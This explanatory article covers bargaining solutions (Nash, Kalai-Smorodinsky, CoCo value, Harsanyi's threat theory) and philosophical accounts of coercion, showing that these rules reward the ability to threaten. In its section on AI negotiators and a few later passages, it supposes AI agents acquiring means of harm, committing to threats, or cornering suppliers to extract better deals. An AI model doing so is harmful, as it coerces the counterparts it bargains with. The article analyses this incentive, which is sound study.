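# Bargaining rules that reward threats, and the risk that cooperative AI systems learn to coerce

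## Bargaining problems and what happens if talks fail

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating. It focuses on bargaining solutions, which are rules that pick one outcome from those the parties could agree on. According to *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), economists can read a bargaining solution as a prediction of how rational negotiators will settle, or as advice to an arbitrator on how the negotiators ought to settle.

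Most well-known solutions to bargaining problems depend on what each party would have if talks failed. A party that can make failure worse for the other side therefore gets a larger share, even though it adds nothing to what the two have to divide. An AI agent built or trained to follow such a rule has a reason to acquire ways of doing harm and to threaten to use them.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

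Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the sale of a house as an example. Aruna would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan would pay anything up to £70,000. A payoff is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to a party. Here it is profit, so a sale at £62,000 has a payoff of £12,000 for Aruna and £8,000 for Mohan. The feasible outcomes are all those the parties could reach by agreement, and theorists usually include lotteries among them, such as a coin toss between two prices.

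An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. A sale at any price between £50,000 and £70,000 is Pareto efficient, so efficiency requires Aruna and Mohan to trade but does not determine the price.

The disagreement point is the list of payoffs the parties get, or are assumed to get, if they fail to agree. In the simplest version of the house sale, both payoffs are zero. The surplus, £20,000 in this case, is how much more the parties get in total by agreeing than by failing to agree. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any one party can cause disagreement by refusing. Nobody has a reason to accept less than their disagreement payoff, and every solution discussed below gives each party at least that much.

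### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The best-known bargaining solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he proposed choosing the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the payoffs are x₁ and x₂ and the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), this product is (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

Nash argued for the product on the grounds that no other rule satisfies four axioms, meaning properties that a reasonable rule should have. The outcome should be Pareto efficient. If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they should get equal payoffs. Changing the units or zero point used to express a party's payoff should not change the agreement. The last axiom, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that if some options disappear but the outcome the rule chose is still available,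 the rule should still choose it.

To prove this, we can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible outcome can have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry force the answer (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only options that the rule did not choose, so the answer stays the same.

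Independence is the contested axiom, because an option that nobody ends up taking may still seem like a good reason to give one party a larger share. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different solution. They define a party's aspiration payoff as the most it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. Their solution is the efficient outcome at which both parties have covered the same fraction of the distance from disagreement payoff to aspiration payoff. It keeps Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and indifference to units, but replaces independence with monotonicity, which the Nash solution violates. Monotonicity requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows without changing the other party's aspiration payoff.

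### Dividing $100 when one side can do harm

Suppose Ana and Ben can share $100 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. Their positions are interchangeable, so both solutions give each of them $50.

Now Ana gains the ability to cost Ben $40 if talks fail. There is still only $100 to divide, but the disagreement point has moved from (0, 0) to (0, −40). A party's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and Ben's has fallen from $0 to −$40.

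The Nash solution is the split that maximizes a × (b + 40), where a is Ana's payoff and b is Ben's. Since b = 100 − a, this equals a × (140 − a), which peaks at a = 70. Ana gets $70 and Ben gets $30, which puts each of them $70 above their payoff at the disagreement point.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also moves in Ana's favor, but by less. Assume that Ben cannot pay her anything beyond the $100. Each of them could then get at most $100, a gain of $100 for Ana and $140 for Ben. The solution gives both the same fraction f of their maximum gain, so Ana gets 100f and Ben gets 140f − 40. These amounts must add up to 100, so f is 7/12 and the split is about $58 to $42.

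The same calculation for other amounts of harm shows how far each rule can be pushed:

| Harm Ana can do to Ben | Nash, no outside payments | Kalai-Smorodinsky, no outside payments | Either rule, with free payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| $40 | 70 / 30 | 58 / 42 | 70 / 30 |
| $100 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 33 | 100 / 0 |
| $150 | 100 / 0 | 71 / 29 | 125 / −25 |

In the last column, Ben can also use his own money. When the harm is $150, he hands over the entire $100 plus $25 of his own.

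### Fifty cents on the dollar

That column rests on transferable utility, the assumption that payoffs are measured in a single currency that the parties can pay each other. This greatly simplifies bargaining, because the parties can first choose whatever makes their total payoff largest and then use payments to divide it however they like. Nash had already observed that bargainers with a common currency should each make the same money profit. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, note that all the major solutions coincide when utility is transferable. From a given disagreement point, they raise both parties' payoffs by the same amount, as far as the total allows.

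The shares follow directly. Call the largest total T. The surplus is T − d₁ − d₂, and each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus. The first party's payoff is therefore

d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (T + d₁ − d₂)/2.

With T = 100, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = −40, this gives Ana her $70. Because d₂ is subtracted and halved, each extra dollar of harm Ana can do to Ben earns her 50 cents.

Aruna can also gain by improving her own fallback. In a variation on the house sale, Muthoo supposes that the market might pick up before the two agree. Aruna would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would buy another house and come out £7,000 ahead. If they are equally patient and equally cautious, in Muthoo's model they split the rest of the surplus evenly, which gives Aruna £8,000 and a price of £58,000. If her fallback were worth £8,000 instead, she would get £10,500. Most people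 would call this fair, since she needs Mohan less. But the formula uses only the difference between her fallback and his, d₁ − d₂, so she would gain just as much by making his fallback £5,000 worse.

A bargaining solution is threat-rewarding if it gives a party more when that party gains a new way to harm the other. The pattern in the $100 example holds for other numbers too. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), by the economist William Thomson, examined what happens when one party's disagreement payoff changes and the feasible outcomes do not. *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) reports Thomson's result that under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party never loses when its own disagreement payoff rises. It follows that a party never gains when that payoff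 falls, and if there are only two parties on an efficient frontier, the other never loses. With three or more parties, a change in one party's disagreement payoff can make a second party better off and a third worse off.

These solutions can't treat threats differently, because their only inputs are the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs mentions the standing criticism that the theory gives the same answer for any two negotiations with the same numbers, however different they are otherwise. Ben's −40 might come from a flood or from Ana's plan to break his windows, and the split would be 70/30 either way. Nash's original theory avoided the issue by covering only cases in which neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash dropped that restriction and let the parties choose their threats. There is dispute over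 whether such harm should count at all, and over what makes it a threat.

### Harm that nobody carries out

In the 70/30 split, Ana never hurts Ben. The $40 loss is part of the disagreement point, the outcome if they make no deal, and they do make one. So a threat can shift money without anyone carrying it out or even mentioning it, as long as both sides know what would happen if talks failed. Someone looking only at the outcome would see a peaceful agreement with uneven shares.

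Waste can also occur earlier, when the parties acquire the means to threaten each other. The ability to do $40 of harm is worth $20 to Ana, so she would pay up to $20 for it. Suppose it costs $15. If only Ana buys it, she ends up with $55 after the expense. Ben faces the same choice, and if both buy, their threats cancel and each ends up with $35. Buying is better for each of them whatever the other does, but each would have had $50 if neither had bought.

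All of this assumes Ben believes Ana would carry out her threat. In a one-shot game, where the parties meet only once, he has good reason to doubt it. Suppose Ana demands $70 and promises to hurt Ben if he refuses. Once he has refused, hurting him gains her nothing, and if it costs her even a dollar, she is better off leaving him alone. Ben can work this out in advance and ignore the demand. Game theorists formalize this reasoning as subgame perfection, which requires each party's plan to remain its best plan from every point the game could reach, including points the parties expect never to reach. Ana's plan fails that test. If she has no other way to make her threat believable, the realistic disagreement point is still (0, 0), and the split should be 50/50.

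In an example from Muthoo, Jake steals $1 million and a corrupt policeman catches him. The policeman can take a bribe or report Jake, who would then lose the money and face a penalty. If the penalty is as bad for Jake as losing another $400,000, putting that loss into the formula gives a bribe of $700,000. Muthoo's answer is $500,000, however harsh the penalty, because the policeman gets nothing by reporting Jake, and Jake knows it. Aruna's and Mohan's fallbacks counted in full because an event outside their control might end the talks, whereas the policeman would have to choose to carry out his threat. Using the formula therefore requires knowing why talks would fail and what the parties would do next.

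A threatener can get around the problem by commitment, which means taking a binding step that makes it carry out a declared policy even when it would later prefer not to. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) treated bargaining as a matter of such tactics, in settings from nuclear retaliation to taking the right of way from a taxi. Muthoo quotes one of Schelling's examples, in which union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 stir up their members to insist on $2. The leaders would then lose their positions if they settled for much less, and the employer knows it. This commitment is partial because the leaders could still back down, and the more they would lose by doing so, the stronger their bargaining position. However, if both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands, neither can give way and the talks collapse.

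Reputation can also make threats credible when the parties expect to meet again or when others are watching. Carrying out a threat that brings no benefit today may be worthwhile if it makes the next demand more believable.

### AI agents as negotiators

An AI agent that negotiates on someone's behalf needs a way to decide what to demand and what to accept. Its developers may build in a bargaining solution, or they may train the agent to get as much as it can and let it find its own policy. If the resulting rule or policy rewards threats, the agent has the same 50-cents-on-the-dollar incentive that Ana had. Even an agent that only wants a good price for its client then has reason to look for leverage over the other side, and the people on that side may never have agreed to bargain under such a rule.

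Software may also make commitment easier. A developer can fix an agent's policy in advance, and a counterpart able to inspect the code could confirm that the agent will carry out its threats. An agent that deals with thousands of counterparts also has a reputation to protect. But a counterpart that cannot inspect the agent has little evidence that it will follow through, since a program lacks the signs of anger or resolve that people read in each other.

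Agents from different developers may also follow different rules. Suppose Ana's agent uses the Nash solution and demands $70, while Ben's uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and demands about $42. Both rules are reasonable, but the demands add up to about $112 and there is only $100. If both agents have committed to their demands, and Ana's has also committed to its threat, the talks fail and Ben loses the $40.

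## Bargaining solutions in which each side chooses its threat

In the $100 example, Ana had only one way to hurt Ben, and that determined the disagreement point. Usually each party has several options if talks fail, some harmful and some not, and the split depends on which one each party would choose. In a variable-threat solution, each party chooses its fallback in advance, knowing that bargaining will start from the outcome the two fallbacks would produce. Each party therefore picks a fallback for its effect on the bargain, even one it would regret if talks actually failed.

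### Nash's 1953 model

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* concerns two parties who can discuss their situation and settle on a joint plan, which Nash assumes they can enforce. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe the model as a competitive stage followed by a cooperative one. It works as follows:

1. Each party declares a threat strategy, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. This can be a single action or a random choice among several, and the party commits itself to carrying it out.
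2. The payoffs that the two threat strategies would produce against each other become the disagreement point.
3. The parties apply the Nash solution from that point. With transferable utility, this means an equal split of the surplus.

A threat strategy need not be a threat in the ordinary sense. It may simply be what the party would have done anyway.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give an example about two neighbors who share a lawn. Suppose Ana has the only working sprinkler, and watering the lawn is worth $1 to her and $5 to Ben. If they never talked, Ana would water it for her own sake and Ben would get his $5 for free. In Nash's model, Ana instead declares that she will leave the lawn dry unless they agree. Ben has no action to respond with, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They split the $6 surplus equally, so Ana waters the lawn and Ben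 pays her $2.

Ana's payoff is (T + d₁ − d₂)/2, where T is the largest total. Threats do not change T, so Ana wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and Ben wants it as small as possible. The difference is 1 − 5 = −4 if Ana waters and 0 if she refuses, so she threatens to refuse. If refusing also cost her $1, perhaps because her flowers would die, the difference would be −1, and she would get $2.50 and Ben $3.50. Kohlberg and Neyman use a similar pair of games to show that a party gains less from a threat that costs it more to carry out.

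The choice of threats is thus a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one party gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value. This is an amount that the first party can guarantee itself on average, and that the second party can stop it from exceeding, as long as both may randomize. If δ is the value of the contest over d₁ − d₂, the parties' payoffs are

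(T + δ)/2 and (T − δ)/2.

So the model gives a single answer, which is an advantage because games with contracts and voluntary commitments usually have many equilibria, as Kalai and Kalai point out.

Without transferable utility, the parties still have opposed interests when they choose threats, because the Nash solution is always on the efficient frontier. According to Kalai and Kalai, the equilibrium payoffs of the threat-choosing game are again unique. But the payoffs now depend on which bargaining solution the parties apply in the last step. Howard Raiffa (also in 1953) and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal (in 1978) proposed versions that use other solutions in that step, including the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

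The model assumes that Ana can commit to her threat. Kalai and Kalai note that Ben could also try to commit, by walking away before hearing any demand. Ana would then water the lawn for her own benefit, and Ben would get $5. Or Ana could tell her gardener to water only if Ben pays $4 and then walk away first, which would give her $5. Nash's model gives neither of them this first move, and its answer of $3 each is halfway between the two outcomes.

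Nash derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, strengthened the derivation from the model by formalizing Nash's suggestion about how to choose among the equilibria of his game. They then applied the same reasoning to parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-shot version.

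### The CoCo value

For two parties with transferable utility, there is a simpler way to calculate the same answer. Write A for Alice's payoff and B for Bob's. Any pair of payoffs splits into two parts:

A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

The first part is the same for both of them, so it describes a game in which their interests coincide. The second part describes a zero-sum game, in which Alice wants (A − B)/2 to be high and Bob wants it to be low. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, solves the two games separately and adds the results:

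Alice's CoCo value = maximum of (A + B)/2, plus the value of the contest over (A − B)/2

Bob's CoCo value = maximum of (A + B)/2, minus the value of the contest over (A − B)/2

The first term is T/2 and the second is δ/2, so these are Nash's formulas with the terms regrouped. Kohlberg and Neyman credit the formula to Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1984, and say that Kalai and Kalai discovered it independently.

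In the standard example, from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach and an airport. In a version with round numbers, the beach has 100 customers and the airport has 50. Alice makes $2 per customer and Bob makes $1. If they go to the same place, they each serve half the customers there.

| Where they sell | Alice's profit | Bob's profit | (A + B)/2 | (A − B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
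| Both at the beach | $100 | $50 | $75 | $25 |
| Alice at the beach, Bob at the airport | $200 | $50 | $125 | $75 |
| Alice at the airport, Bob at the beach | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Both at the airport | $50 | $25 | $37.50 | $12.50 |

The cooperative part is largest, at $125 each, when Alice goes to the beach and Bob goes to the airport. In the competitive part, the beach is the better choice for each of them whatever the other does, so both go there and the value is $25. Alice's CoCo value is therefore 125 + 25 = $150, and Bob's is 125 − 25 = $100. In practice, Alice sells at the beach, makes $200 and pays $50 to Bob, who makes another $50 at the airport. The contest at the beach never takes place and is used only to set the payment.

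Once Alice is at the beach, Bob makes $50 wherever he goes. Joining her would cost her $100, and she pays him half of that, $50, to stay away. In one of Kalai and Kalai's own versions, the weaker seller would make $50 by joining the stronger one at the beach but only $40 at the airport, and the stronger seller pays $55.

Kalai and Kalai also describe how the parties could reach this result voluntarily. The parties agree to share all profits equally, and the one that is weaker in the competitive game agrees to make a fixed payment to the stronger one. Alice and Bob would each take $125, and Bob would pay Alice $25. Because the payment is fixed, both want the total profit to be as large as possible. If one party declines to join, the other plays its best strategy from the competitive game. When each expects this of the other, neither can gain by declining.

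The CoCo value is the only rule for such games that satisfies six axioms:

- The parties' payoffs add up to the largest total available.
- Adding a fixed amount to a party's payoff in every outcome raises its final payoff by that amount and leaves the other party's unchanged.
- A party that gets more than the other in every outcome does not end up with less than the other.
- Adding an action that is equivalent to a random mix of existing actions changes nothing.
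- Gaining an extra available action never lowers a party's payoff. This axiom is called action monotonicity.
- Gaining extra information never lowers a party's payoff.

If both parties know everything relevant, the first five axioms are enough. Action monotonicity is the axiom that forces the rule to reward threats, since an extra action may be a way to do harm.

Information can also change the split. Kalai and Kalai consider a version in which the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days. If neither seller knows the weather in advance, the weaker seller's CoCo value is $95 and the stronger seller's is $145. If only the stronger seller has a perfect forecast, the weaker seller's value falls to $85 and the stronger seller's rises to $175.

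### What a hostile option is worth

The hot-dog sellers can hurt each other only by competing for customers, but the formula works in the same way for deliberate harm. Suppose that Alice can do nothing except pay, while Bob chooses among three options:

| Bob's option | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | (A + B)/2 | (A − B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $10 | $41 | $25.50 | −$15.50 |
| Joint-best | $60 | $31 | $45.50 | $14.50 |
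| Hostile | −$100 | $40 | −$30 | −$70 |

Without the hostile option, the cooperative part is worth $45.50 to each of them. In the competitive part, Bob picks the selfish option, which is worth −$15.50 to Alice and $15.50 to Bob. Alice's CoCo value is therefore $30 and Bob's is $61. Bob takes the joint-best option, and Alice pays him $30 of the $60 she gets from it. Each ends up $20 better off than if they had made no deal and Bob had acted selfishly.

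When Bob also has the hostile option, he would not choose it for its own sake, because the selfish option pays him $1 more. The cooperative part is still worth $45.50 to each, but Bob's best move in the competitive part now gives Alice −$70. Her CoCo value falls to 45.50 − 70 = −$24.50, and Bob's rises to $115.50. Bob still takes the joint-best option and never uses the hostile one. Alice pays him the $60 she gets from the joint-best option, plus $24.50 of her own money. This is better for her than the $100 she would lose if he used the hostile option, but she would have been $34.50 better off if he had acted selfishly.

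The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that Bob's best fallback, before he gains the new option, leaves Alice with a and Bob with b. Compared with that fallback, the new option does h of harm to Alice and costs Bob c. The difference between Bob's fallback payoff and Alice's rises from b − a to b − a + h − c. Bob's final payoff includes half of this difference, so he gains

(h − c)/2,

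or half of what remains after subtracting the cost to the threatener from the harm to the target. Alice loses the same amount. In this example h is $110 and c is $1, so Bob gains $54.50. If he later found a second hostile option with a smaller net effect, it would add nothing, because he would still choose the first one as his threat.

A threat is useful only if it hurts the target more than it hurts the threatener. Otherwise, the threatener would do better to keep the old fallback. Kalai and Kalai compare two games in which both parties get $2 if the first party cooperates. If she can reduce the other's payoff to zero at no cost to herself, she gets $3 and the other gets $1. If doing so would cost her more than $2, each gets $2, as if she had no threat.

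The target must also be unable to evade the threat. If Alice has actions of her own, she can use them in the competitive game to protect herself. If she could block the harm from the hostile option for free, the option would be worth nothing to Bob, and she would be back at $30. If blocking it cost her $4, the option would be worth just under $2 to Bob, about half the cost of her defense. She would lose that amount even though Bob never attacks and she never buys the defense.

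The pseudonymous writer Diffractor gives a simpler case in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. One party gains an option that it does not care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the CoCo value, the first party can demand $500 for leaving the option unused. Diffractor also imagines someone inventing the Cruciatus curse, a torture spell from the Harry Potter books. The inventor never has to cast it, because others will pay to avoid a fight with someone who could. Diffractor concludes from this incentive to acquire threats that bargaining theory needs a different rule, though others reply that rewarding such power is not a flaw in a bargaining solution.

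### More than two parties

With three or more parties, some can join forces against the rest. The best-known rule for dividing money within a group is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. A member's Shapley value is the amount that its arrival adds to what the group can earn, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

Calculating it requires knowing what each coalition (any set of the parties) could earn by itself, which often depends on what everyone else does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the coalition's maximin value. Kohlberg and Neyman report that Shapley had doubts about this approach. The outsiders might be able to hold a coalition to a low payoff only by ruining themselves, and the maximin value doesn't reflect that harm.

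John Harsanyi's *A Simplified Bargaining Model for the n-Person Cooperative Game* (1963) extended Nash's theory of threats to any number of parties. When utility is transferable, each coalition's threat power is the value of a zero-sum game between the coalition and all the other parties acting together. The coalition tries to maximize its total payoff minus theirs, and the other parties try to minimize that difference.

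The difference matters when two firms with unequal costs agree to stop competing and share a monopoly profit. Either firm could flood the market and leave the other with nothing, so neither can guarantee itself any profit, and Shapley's original method divides the money equally. But flooding the market costs the firm with higher production costs more, which makes its threat weaker. If the low-cost firm would make $100 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm would make $60, the formula that Kohlberg and Neyman derive from Harsanyi's method gives the low-cost firm $70 and the high-cost firm $30.

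Their general formula is an average of threat powers. For each coalition size k, take the average threat power of all the k-member coalitions that include party i, and call it δᵢ,ₖ. If there are n parties, party i gets

(δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)/n.

The last term is the threat power of the coalition of all parties, which equals the largest total because that coalition has no opponents. With two parties, the formula gives (δ + T)/2, as in Nash's model.

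One of their examples shows that a threat can become more valuable as a group grows. Suppose several partners would each make $60 from a project, and one of them, Carol, can block it. If she has only one partner, the power to block is worth nothing, because using it would cost each of them $60. With two partners, Carol's threat power is $0 alone and $60 together with either partner, and the threat power of all three is $180. Carol gets the average of these three amounts, $80, and the others get $50 each. As the number of partners grows, her share approaches a quarter of the total.

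An official with no stake in a project can also get about a quarter of its value if many people benefit from it and the official can block it. Kohlberg and Neyman treat payments to such an official as bribes. If the project needs approval from two officials, together they get about 42%. If either official's approval is enough, they get only about 8.5%, because each can undercut the other's threat.

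Punishing officials who carry out such threats can reduce the bribes. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) suppose that an official who blocks a project without good reason faces an expected penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output. The official's share is then multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected penalty of half the lost output would reduce the share from 25% to about 6%.

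The method can also make a bystander pay for an outcome that would have happened anyway. In another example from Kohlberg and Neyman, two players can coordinate on an outcome that gives $2 to each of them and $2 to a third player, who has no actions to choose from. The two active players would choose this outcome if they were alone, because it is the best one for them. Yet the solution has the third player pay each of them about 22 cents not to do something worse.

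Kohlberg and Neyman derive this solution from different axioms than those for the CoCo value. One of their axioms, balanced threats, requires that all parties get zero if every coalition's threat power is zero. Action monotonicity follows from the formula, though it is not one of their axioms. Roger Myerson took another approach in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978), in which every set of players chooses a joint threat before a settlement rule determines the outcome. For transferable utility, two axioms determine a unique settlement rule, which is closely related to the Shapley value.

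Researchers have begun to adapt these methods for learning agents. In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023) study agents that act repeatedly in an environment that changes in response to their actions. The researchers aim to calculate payments that make cooperation worthwhile for every agent. One of their methods scores each coalition by how it would do in a long-run contest against all the other agents. The other repeats the one-shot calculation in every situation the agents could face, taking future payoffs into account. The two methods always agree when there are two agents but can differ when there are more.

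Because 12 agents can form 4,095 coalitions, Chen and colleagues also tested estimates based on a sample. Sampling 3,000 coalitions in a 12-agent game made the calculation much faster, with fairly small errors. Both methods build on Harsanyi's, so an agent that gained a useful way to harm the others could claim larger payments for cooperating, as Bob did.

### One solution with several special cases

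Harsanyi's theory also covers parties that have no common currency. This general form includes the Nash solution, the Shapley value and the CoCo value as special cases. Diffractor explained this connection in two earlier posts.

The connection depends on exchange rates. A small move along the efficient frontier raises one party's payoff and lowers another's. The ratio of these changes at a given point serves as an exchange rate, which we can use to convert everyone's payoffs into an imaginary common currency. We then calculate the transferable-utility solution in that currency. The point is a solution if the calculation gives every party exactly what it already receives there. If the calculation requires one party to pay another, the point is not a solution, because nobody can make a payment in an imaginary currency.

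For example, suppose that two parties have a disagreement point of (0, 0) and can reach any nonnegative payoffs with 3x₁ + x₂ = 120. One unit of the first party's payoff trades for three units of the second's. Measured in the second party's units, the total is 120 and each party should get 60, which is 20 in the first party's own units. The Nash solution gives the same answer, since the product x₁x₂ = x₁(120 − 3x₁) is largest when x₁ = 20.

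If the parties have a real currency, no conversion is needed, and the solution for two parties is the CoCo value. The solution is the Shapley value when a coalition's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. For instance, people who can only trade goods they already own can harm each other only by refusing to trade.

The general solution needs strong assumptions. Parties must be able to make binding agreements and commit to threats they would rather not carry out. Members of a coalition must be able to act as a single party. Kalai and Kalai warn that when the parties are countries, it may be hard to find an arbitrator who can enforce their commitments. The parties must also know what everyone could do and how much everyone would value each outcome. In Kalai and Kalai's two-party version, it is enough that they can verify this afterward. Harsanyi proved that a solution exists under certain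 conditions, but there may be more than one when three or more parties have no common currency.

The theory also counts every action a party could take, even those the party has no right to take. Even if Bob's hostile option were a crime, Alice would still have to pay him $84.50.

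## What counts as a threat, and whether it should affect the bargain

Most people would say that a bargaining rule should not make Alice pay Bob to refrain from a crime. But a rule that ignores threats needs a way to recognize them, which is hard because nearly every negotiator gets something by making refusal unpleasant. A robber will hurt a passerby unless she pays him, and Aruna will keep the house Mohan wants unless he pays her, so both the passerby and Mohan face an unwelcome outcome if they refuse.

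### Harm compared with what?

The usual answer is that a threat would leave its target worse off and an offer would not. Philosophers call the point of comparison a baseline. Much of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains how to apply a baseline. Every conditional proposal has two possible outcomes, and we ask whether the one the target likes less is worse than the baseline.

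A robber will hurt a passerby if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. She would rather hand them over than be hurt. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent will provide a vacation if a customer pays, but not otherwise. The customer would rather pay than go without, but people don't normally get free vacations, so the agent is making an offer.

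Payoffs alone cannot determine what counts as a threat. In the encyclopedia's example, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug, and either way the target pays or dies. A bargaining solution that uses only payoffs would need extra information to treat the two cases differently, and people disagree about what that information should be.

### What the speaker would do anyway

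In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings by the speaker's incentives. Someone makes a threat by saying they will respond to a refusal with an action they would then clearly prefer not to take. If they would want to take it anyway, the statement is a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot him is a threat. A warning gives the other side true information, which can help both sides avoid an outcome neither wants.

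Schelling disagreed with the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who thought that a plausible threat had to hurt the target more than the threatener. In a version of his example, Ben chooses between two joint projects. The first pays him $2 and Ana $1, and the second pays him $1 and Ana $2. Ana can wreck either project, leaving both with nothing. If she convinces Ben that she will wreck the first, he chooses the second, because $1 is better than nothing. The threat would work just as well if carrying it out cost Ana far more than it cost Ben. In Nash's model, such a threat would be worthless. According to Schelling, this is because Nash's threatener only shifts the point from which the two then bargain, and does not demand a particular outcome.

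Commitment makes Schelling's test harder to apply. Suppose Ana binds herself to break Ben's windows and tells him afterward. By then she has an incentive to follow through, so Schelling would say that her message is in effect a warning. But her earlier commitment created that incentive, so the test has to be based on what the speaker would have wanted before taking any steps to gain leverage.

With software, developers may take those steps when they build it. A developer could train an agent to enjoy breaking windows for its own sake. The agent could then give only warnings, not threats, but Ben would be no better off. To classify its demands correctly, he would have to know why the developer gave it that preference.

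### What would happen without the speaker

Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was too unstable. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away the speaker's contribution. Without the merchant, the customers would have none of his goods, so a high price is not a threat.

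Frankfurt's test and Schelling's can give opposite answers. In the example of the neighbors who share a lawn, Ana owns the only working sprinkler and says she will leave the lawn dry unless Ben pays. Since she would otherwise water it for her own sake, she is making a threat by Schelling's test. But if Ana did not exist, the lawn would be dry, so by Frankfurt's test she is only asking to be paid for a service.

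Another difficulty is that the speaker may have caused the target's need. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from David Zimmerman in which a destitute person on an island is offered work for barely enough to live on. The job is better than starving, but suppose the person is stuck there only because the employer prevents anyone from building boats. Zimmerman concludes that the offer is coercive because he compares it with what the person could have had without that interference. It is unclear how far back to look for interference, so an AI agent that buys up every rival supplier and names its price a year later would be hard to classify.

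A related test is whether the target would have been better off if the speaker could not reach them. Schelling observed that a racketeer cannot sell protection to someone who is never home, and that a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom without contacting the family. By contrast, people who miss an offer lose a chance to trade, and people who miss a warning may suffer harm they could have avoided. However, being unreachable helps only before the speaker commits to the threat. After that, a target who cannot be reached loses the chance to prevent the harm.

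### What the target is entitled to

The "normal" course of events can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick showed the difference with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the target prefers.

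Michael Gorr suggested letting the target's preferences decide in every case. The encyclopedia's objection is that, on this view, a power company that cut off customers for not paying would be coercing them, because people would like to get their electricity for free. Alan Wertheimer instead compares a proposal with what the target ought to have, which often means what the target has a right to. He adds that a threat coerces only if the target has no reasonable choice but to give in.

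Wertheimer's baseline matches many ordinary judgments, but Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes some difficult cases. In one, a blackmailer threatens to report someone's crimes to the police. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and criminals have no right to the blackmailer's silence, yet most people think the blackmailer is doing something wrong. Some philosophers therefore add that the threatened act, even if legitimate, must not be unduly connected to the demand. In another case, a police officer makes a legitimate threat by telling someone to drop a gun or be shot, but many philosophers would still call it coercion.

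A bargaining rule based on entitlements would need a list of rights that both parties accept. Two towns that disagree over who owns a river have no such list, and each will regard the other's refusal to back down as a threat.

An account of coercion can also do without a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that look at how the target's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. Kiener describes one view that uses no baseline, Scott Anderson's, in which people coerce others when they use a large difference in power to limit what the others can do. On this view, we would look at what an agent is able to do, not only at how it words its proposals.

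### Four cases

The baselines disagree about familiar kinds of bargaining:

| Case | Compared with what the speaker would do anyway | Compared with the speaker's absence | Compared with what the target is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker will bin a loaf unless a customer pays | A threat only if he would rather give it away | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Workers will strike unless their pay rises | A threat if they would rather work for the old wage | Not a threat, unless they also keep out replacements | Depends on their contract and the law |
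| A driver heading for another car will not swerve | A threat if he would rather swerve than crash | A threat, but so is the other driver's refusal | Depends on who has the right of way |
| A group will punish members who cheat | A threat if it would rather let the cheating go | A threat if the penalty exceeds the benefits of membership | Not a threat if the members accepted the rules |

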